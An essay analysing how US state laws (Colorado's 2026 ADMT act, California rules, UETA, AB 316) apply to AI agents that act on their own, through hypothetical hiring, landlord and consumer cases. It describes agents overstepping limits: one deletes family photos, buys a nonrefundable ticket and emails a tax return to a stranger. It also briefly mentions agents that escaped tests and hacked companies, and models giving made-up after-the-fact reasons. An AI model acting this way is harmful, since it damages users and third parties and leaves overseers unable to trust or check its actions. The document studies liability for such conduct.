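Most of the laws on automated decisions and chatbots are written for software that produces something for a person to read, such as a score or a reply. An AI agent also acts, for example by sending an email, moving a file or spending money. Businesses already have access to agents for routine work. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for business customers in early December 2026. OpenAI says the agents "can take on ongoing responsibilities".

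### An agent that finds and rejects applicants

Suppose a company with branches in Denver and San Diego needs service technicians. It gives an AI agent the job description and access to a recruiting site and the company's email and calendar. The agent looks at 1,000 online profiles and invites 200 people to apply, and 120 do. It rejects 80 of them after reading their answers. It closes 30 more files because those applicants did not accept an interview time within 24 hours, and it books interviews for the other ten. No one at the company reviews any of this before the interviews.

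If California's privacy law covers the company, the state's rules on automated decisions clearly apply to the 80 rejections, because no qualified person analyzed them. The applicants then have all the rights those rules provide.

Coverage under Colorado's 2026 act depends on a technology's "output". The company could argue that its agent produced none because it only sent rejection emails and never showed anyone a score. That argument is weak, because the agent had to classify an applicant as unsuitable before rejecting her, and classifications are output under the act whether or not a human sees them. A consequential decision can also be a "decision, determination, or action made about a consumer", so the email itself may qualify. If the act said only "decision", employers could argue that software doesn't decide anything.

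The attorney general's rules fit agents less well. He adopted them on November 19, 2026, although they were not yet final in early December, according to Staney. The rules presume that an output influenced a decision if it was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", but nobody reviewed the agent's output here. Both August drafts had an alternative for outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees, which suits an agent better. The attorney general could probably win without a presumption, since only the agent's output affected the 80 applicants. But it would be strange to require evidence from an employer whose recruiter glanced at a score and not from one whose recruiter looked at nothing.

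The Denver applicants could ask for a human review, to the extent that one is commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish within 45, and that AI "may not assist". If all 80 applicants were in Denver and each asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 40 hours, while the agent may have sent the rejections in an afternoon. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected to a similar ban in the August draft, arguing that insurers and banks routinely use AI to help with reviews. But if the reviewer relied on another agent's summary, the applicant might never get a person's judgment of her file.

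A reviewer may also find a mistake only after the company has hired one of the ten people it interviewed. The August draft would have required companies, "where possible", to put an adverse outcome on hold during a review. The Chamber of Commerce correctly replied that this would delay hiring. An employer could reduce the delay by having a person check the agent's rejections before it sends them.

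The 800 people whom the agent never contacted are in the weakest position. Colorado's act excludes "search" and advertising from consequential decisions, so the company could argue that its agent was only searching. A regulator could answer that the act covers "selection for" a job and that choosing whom to invite is selection. Even if the regulator prevailed, the notice would do little for these people, because a company can meet the requirement by posting it where consumers interact with the company, and these people never did. Illinois's ban on AI with discriminatory effects comes closer to covering them because it includes recruitment.

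An agent can also search for applicants nationwide, so it matters whether the act protects people outside Colorado. Littler's *Colorado amends its artificial intelligence law*, an analysis by an employment-law firm, states that the act does not cover applicants who live outside the state. Yet the definition of a consumer includes "any individual" whose opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates. CCIA, a trade association, objected in its July comments, *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), that this phrase reaches well beyond the state's borders. A Kansan rejected for the Denver job seems to fit the phrase. But the same sentence separately lists job applicants who are Colorado residents, which would be unnecessary if the definition already covered every applicant for a Colorado job.

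### One decision or thirty small ones

The 30 closed files are harder to classify. Colorado excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as routine scheduling, administrative routing and the communication of decisions, but only if they do not materially influence who gets the opportunity. Missing the 24-hour deadline ended these people's applications, so the exclusion should not apply. The company would say that they withdrew, but an applicant may have missed the deadline because they were working a double shift when the message came.

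Agents make this kind of dispute more likely because they divide a decision into steps that each look clerical. An agent may choose search terms, drop incomplete profiles, sort replies by date and offer interview times. If five such steps each remove 10 percent of the people who reach them, only about 59 of every 100 people remain.

CCIA suggested testing whether removing an output "would leave the outcome unchanged in the substantial majority of cases". Each of the five steps would easily pass that test, even though together they deny 41 people in 100 a chance at the job. The statute's test is better because it is based on whether an output affected the outcome of a decision about a particular consumer, and the third step was decisive for anyone it removed.

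Small disparities between groups can compound across steps in the same way. If women get through each of the five steps at 95 percent of men's rate, every step is well above the 80 percent threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb. Over all five, women get through at 77 percent of men's rate, which is below the threshold. An employer that tests each component separately could miss this disparity, so a test for bias has to compare the people who entered the process with those who came out of it.

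It is also hard to tell when a company's deadline starts. CCIA gave the example of software that calculates a risk score on day 1, which an employer uses in an employment action on day 30. It asked whether the company's 30 days to explain an adverse outcome begin with the score or with the action, and argued for the action. That answer is sensible, because people don't want 15 notices about intermediate steps and most couldn't tell which of them mattered.

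But if the deadline runs from the last step, the explanation should cover the earlier ones. Otherwise, an employer could truthfully tell an applicant that she missed a deadline and leave out that a low score on day 1 had put her at the back of the line for interview times. According to Crenshaw, under the August draft a deployer does not comply if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision. He objected that this would in effect ban systems that nobody can reverse-engineer. To explain an agent's decision, the company would at least need a record of what the agent did at each step. Asking the agent afterward is not a good substitute, because a model can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what happened.

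### A landlord who ignores the use policy

Suppose a Denver landlord with 12 apartments connects a general-purpose assistant to his email. He has 25 applications for one vacancy and tells the assistant to pick the best tenant and turn down the others. Its terms of use forbid this use, but the assistant sends 24 rejections while he is at lunch.

A company that offers such an assistant would like to rely on Colorado's exclusion for chat technology with a suitable use policy. The exclusion is harder to claim when the assistant can act. Turning down 24 tenants goes beyond answering questions or making recommendations, although the company could argue that a rejection email is "other content", which the exclusion also allows.

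| | Role under Colorado's 2026 act | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Deployer | Advance notice, an explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct data, human review where commercially reasonable, and records for three years |
| Company that offers the assistant | Probably a developer, because a customer uses its product in a covered decision | No documentation, because it did not market, configure, sell or license the product for this use |

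The landlord's explanation may contain little detail. If an applicant asks, the landlord has to identify the tool, its version, its developer and the personal data it used, but only as far as the developer has given him that information. This developer had no duty to give him any. He can name the product and list what was in the applications, but he may not know whether the assistant also looked up the applicants online.

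The landlord could also become a developer. The act's definition of a developer includes anyone who deliberately changes a tool in a way that materially alters its intended or configured use, and detailed standing instructions for choosing tenants might do that. He is exempt as long as he uses the result only in his own business. If he sells his setup to other landlords, he loses the exemption, and he, rather than the assistant's maker, would have to supply the documentation.

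If the assistant turned down every family with children, the landlord could not use that as a defense under the act by blaming the assistant. The assistant's maker would not share the landlord's liability under the act, because the maker never intended this use.

CCIA and the Chamber asked for a rule that a developer cannot lose its exclusion because of a customer's intentions. They also wanted a general ban in the terms of use to be enough, without active monitoring. They have a point, since a company can't easily know why somebody started a chat. It may be able to find out when the customer uses an agent, because the agent's actions often pass through the company's servers, but few people would want the company to read their email to check.

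Protecting the developer could also free the landlord, the same problem that arises with the recruiter who pasted a résumé into a chatbot. The attorney general's office could avoid this by judging the developer on what it offered and the landlord, as deployer, on what it did. The developer would then owe nothing, and the 24 applicants would keep their rights against the landlord.

That approach still requires a way to establish what a developer offered. CCIA proposed looking at contract terms, whether a product is purpose-built, and whether the developer supplies templates for consequential decisions. It did not want general descriptions of a product's abilities, customers' questions, or published examples that "happen to include" covered subjects to count as actual knowledge of a covered use. Suppose the assistant's website lists suggested uses, including a ready-made prompt for sorting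 rental applications. The prompt could count as either a template or an example. Because it shows a landlord how to do what the assistant's terms forbid, a regulator should give it more weight than those terms.

In California, the use policy would not matter, but a landlord with 12 apartments is probably too small for the privacy law to cover.

### Several companies behind one rejection

The landlord ran the assistant himself. Suppose the Denver employer instead hires a staffing agency. The agency runs a recruiting agent built on another company's model and buys background data from a broker. The employer sees only the ten finalists, and an applicant the agent rejected may never learn the employer's name.

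Colorado's act defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state that "deploys" covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but it does not define "deploys". The Colorado Department of Law acknowledged in its August notice that the act does not explicitly address deployers that rely on a tool someone else operates. The department asked whether the rules should define "deploy" and "ADMT vendor". It also asked which company should be responsible when an employer relies on a staffing agency's tool, and whether the answer should change if the agency deals with the applicants directly.

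Holding only one of the two companies responsible would work poorly. If only the staffing agency is responsible, the employer can avoid the act by outsourcing. If only the employer is, it has to use another company's records to explain rejections it never saw. Colorado's privacy law requires processors, which are companies that handle data for another company, to help that company comply. The department also asked whether vendors should have similar duties. Those duties would suit a staffing agency that applies the employer's criteria, but not one whose agent sets its own criteria and sends the rejections, since that agency is making decisions and should be responsible for them.

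Another question was whether a vendor should be exempt when its customer is. If so, a company running an agent that decides which patients a hospital calls back might have no duties to the patients, because the act exempts most of the hospital's decisions.

The October draft put much of the burden on deployers. According to Crenshaw, it assumed that a deployer knows where its vendor gets any information it uses, including where a data broker got its files. If the deployer did not hold the data itself, it would have 15 days to give the consumer a list of every third party that did. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many vendors and asked that deployers be required to name only those who supplied the data to them directly.

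For a conventional scoring tool, an employer could solve most of the problem by requiring the vendor to list its sources in the contract. An agent may choose its sources as it goes, opening a news story about one applicant and an old court record about another, so the vendor could not list them in advance. Somebody would have to log the sources the agent opened for each applicant, and the act does not clearly require this. It requires deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", but its examples are version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes, none of which record what the software did.

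### A consumer's own agent

Suppose a woman in Fresno asks her agent to check fares to Boston, free some space on her laptop and send her tax return to her accountant. The agent buys a $900 nonrefundable ticket, deletes a folder of family photographs it mistakes for duplicates, and emails the return to a stranger with the accountant's surname.

No decision-based law applies, because nobody decided whether she could have a job, a loan or a home. The word "action" in Colorado's law doesn't change this, because the action must be about a consumer and relate to a covered domain, and neither a plane ticket nor a photo folder does. An agent that took out an expensive loan in her name would come closer to being covered, since lending is a covered domain. But the rights to an explanation and a review depend on an adverse outcome, and the lender would not have denied her the loan or necessarily given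 her worse terms than similar borrowers.

The other AI statutes don't apply to her case either. She was not in the kind of crisis that a chatbot law covers, and the Texas act would require intent to harm, which the company did not have. The frontier-model laws probably did not require reports even when agents escaped from tests and hacked other companies, so they don't cover a deleted folder. Her remedies, if any, come from law that mostly predates modern AI.

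Every state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. If a woman's AI agent buys a plane ticket, the airline therefore has a good argument that she bought it.

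The model law also lets an individual undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and had no chance to correct it, but here her own agent made the mistake. If her agent clicked through a confirmation page on the airline's website, the airline can say that it offered a chance to correct the error. She may not get the money back from her bank either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges, but she gave the agent her card details, so the bank could say that she authorized it to pay.

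Consumer-protection law would help if the company had falsely advertised that its agent always asks before buying anything. A state attorney general could act on that claim without showing that an "agent" or a "decision" was involved. The law would help much less if the company had clearly warned the user that the agent makes mistakes and might spend money.

She could sue for negligence over the erased photographs and the tax return sent to a stranger, arguing that a careful company would have made the agent move files to a trash folder instead of erasing them, and confirm a new address before sending a tax return to it. Her argument is stronger because these precautions would cost the company little. But courts are often reluctant to award damages for careless conduct that injures nobody and damages nothing physical, and the terms of service probably limit what the company has to pay. Product-liability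 law has similar limits, and courts disagree about when software is a product. If the stranger used the return to open accounts in her name, she could at least point to a financial loss.

### California's AB 316

In any of these lawsuits, California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

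AB 316 has none of the limits on subject matter that exclude the Fresno case from other statutes, so it applies to the loss of a photograph as well as the loss of a job. It is also broader than Colorado's rule against blaming automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which applies only when a company used the technology in a consequential decision.

However, AB 316 removes one defense but does not create a claim. The woman must still show that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it. The company can still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the deletion. It can also blame her for giving an instruction as vague as "Free some space," and a jury might assign her part of the fault.

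The word "used" also applies to consumers. If a consumer's agent deleted a roommate's files from a shared drive, the roommate could sue her, and she could not defend herself by saying the agent acted without instructions. She could say she had no reason to expect the deletion, which is often true for an ordinary user. That defense is harder for a company that has tested the agent and read thousands of complaints about it.

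### Whether agents need their own legal definition

Legislators have begun to mention agents in statutes. A 2025 Oregon law bars nonhuman entities, including an "agent powered by artificial intelligence", from using titles such as "registered nurse". That same year, Delaware's legislature asked the state's AI commission to design a program for testing agentic AI under relaxed rules. Neither measure regulates what an agent may do with someone's money or files.

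The case for a separate term is that agents need duties that make no sense for a résumé ranker. A statute could require an agent to get approval before doing anything irreversible, keep a log of its actions, identify itself to the people it contacts and stop on command. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that agents raise problems familiar from the law on human agents, such as how much discretion to give them and how to keep them loyal. Kolt wants new legal and technical arrangements that would make agents' activities visible and establish who is liable for them.

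Kolt describes agents as systems that can plan and execute complex tasks with limited human involvement. He wasn't drafting a statute, but a legislature might well start from his description. The hiring agent would easily meet it. The landlord's assistant would meet it when it sent the 24 rejections. If it had ranked the applicants and the landlord had sent the emails himself, it might not, although the applicants would be no better off. The Fresno agent might not meet it either, because buying a plane ticket isn't a complex task.

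"Limited human involvement" is the weakest part of the definition, because a company could have its agent ask for approval before every step and then argue that its product was no longer an agent. Most users would soon be approving the requests without reading them. California requires a human reviewer to understand and analyze the output, which is reasonable for a loan officer but not for someone using an agent to clear space on a laptop. The 1999 definition of an electronic agent has the same weakness, because it also depends on the absence of human review.

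People who prefer technology-neutral law can point out that the 1999 act still resolves the question about the plane ticket, whether or not the result is a good one. Its drafters anticipated programs that would act autonomously and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Negligence law applies without a definition of an agent. CCIA makes a related argument about Colorado's exclusions, saying they should depend on what a tool does and not on whether it uses machine learning. New York's first definition of an AI companion soon proved too narrow, which is another reason for caution about technology-specific definitions.

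For compensation after the fact, the technology-neutral side has the better argument. AB 316 removed the most important defense with only a broad definition of AI, and the remaining obstacles, such as liability waivers and limits on recovering financial losses, have little to do with whether the software was an agent. No existing law clearly requires an agent to ask before it erases a folder, but a legislature could create that duty without defining agents. It could require any software, whether an advanced model or a 20-line script, to get a consumer's specific approval before it spends her money, permanently deletes her files or sends her private documents to someone new. That rule would have saved the Fresno woman's photographs, but it would not have helped the 24 rental applicants, because the landlord would have approved every rejection.
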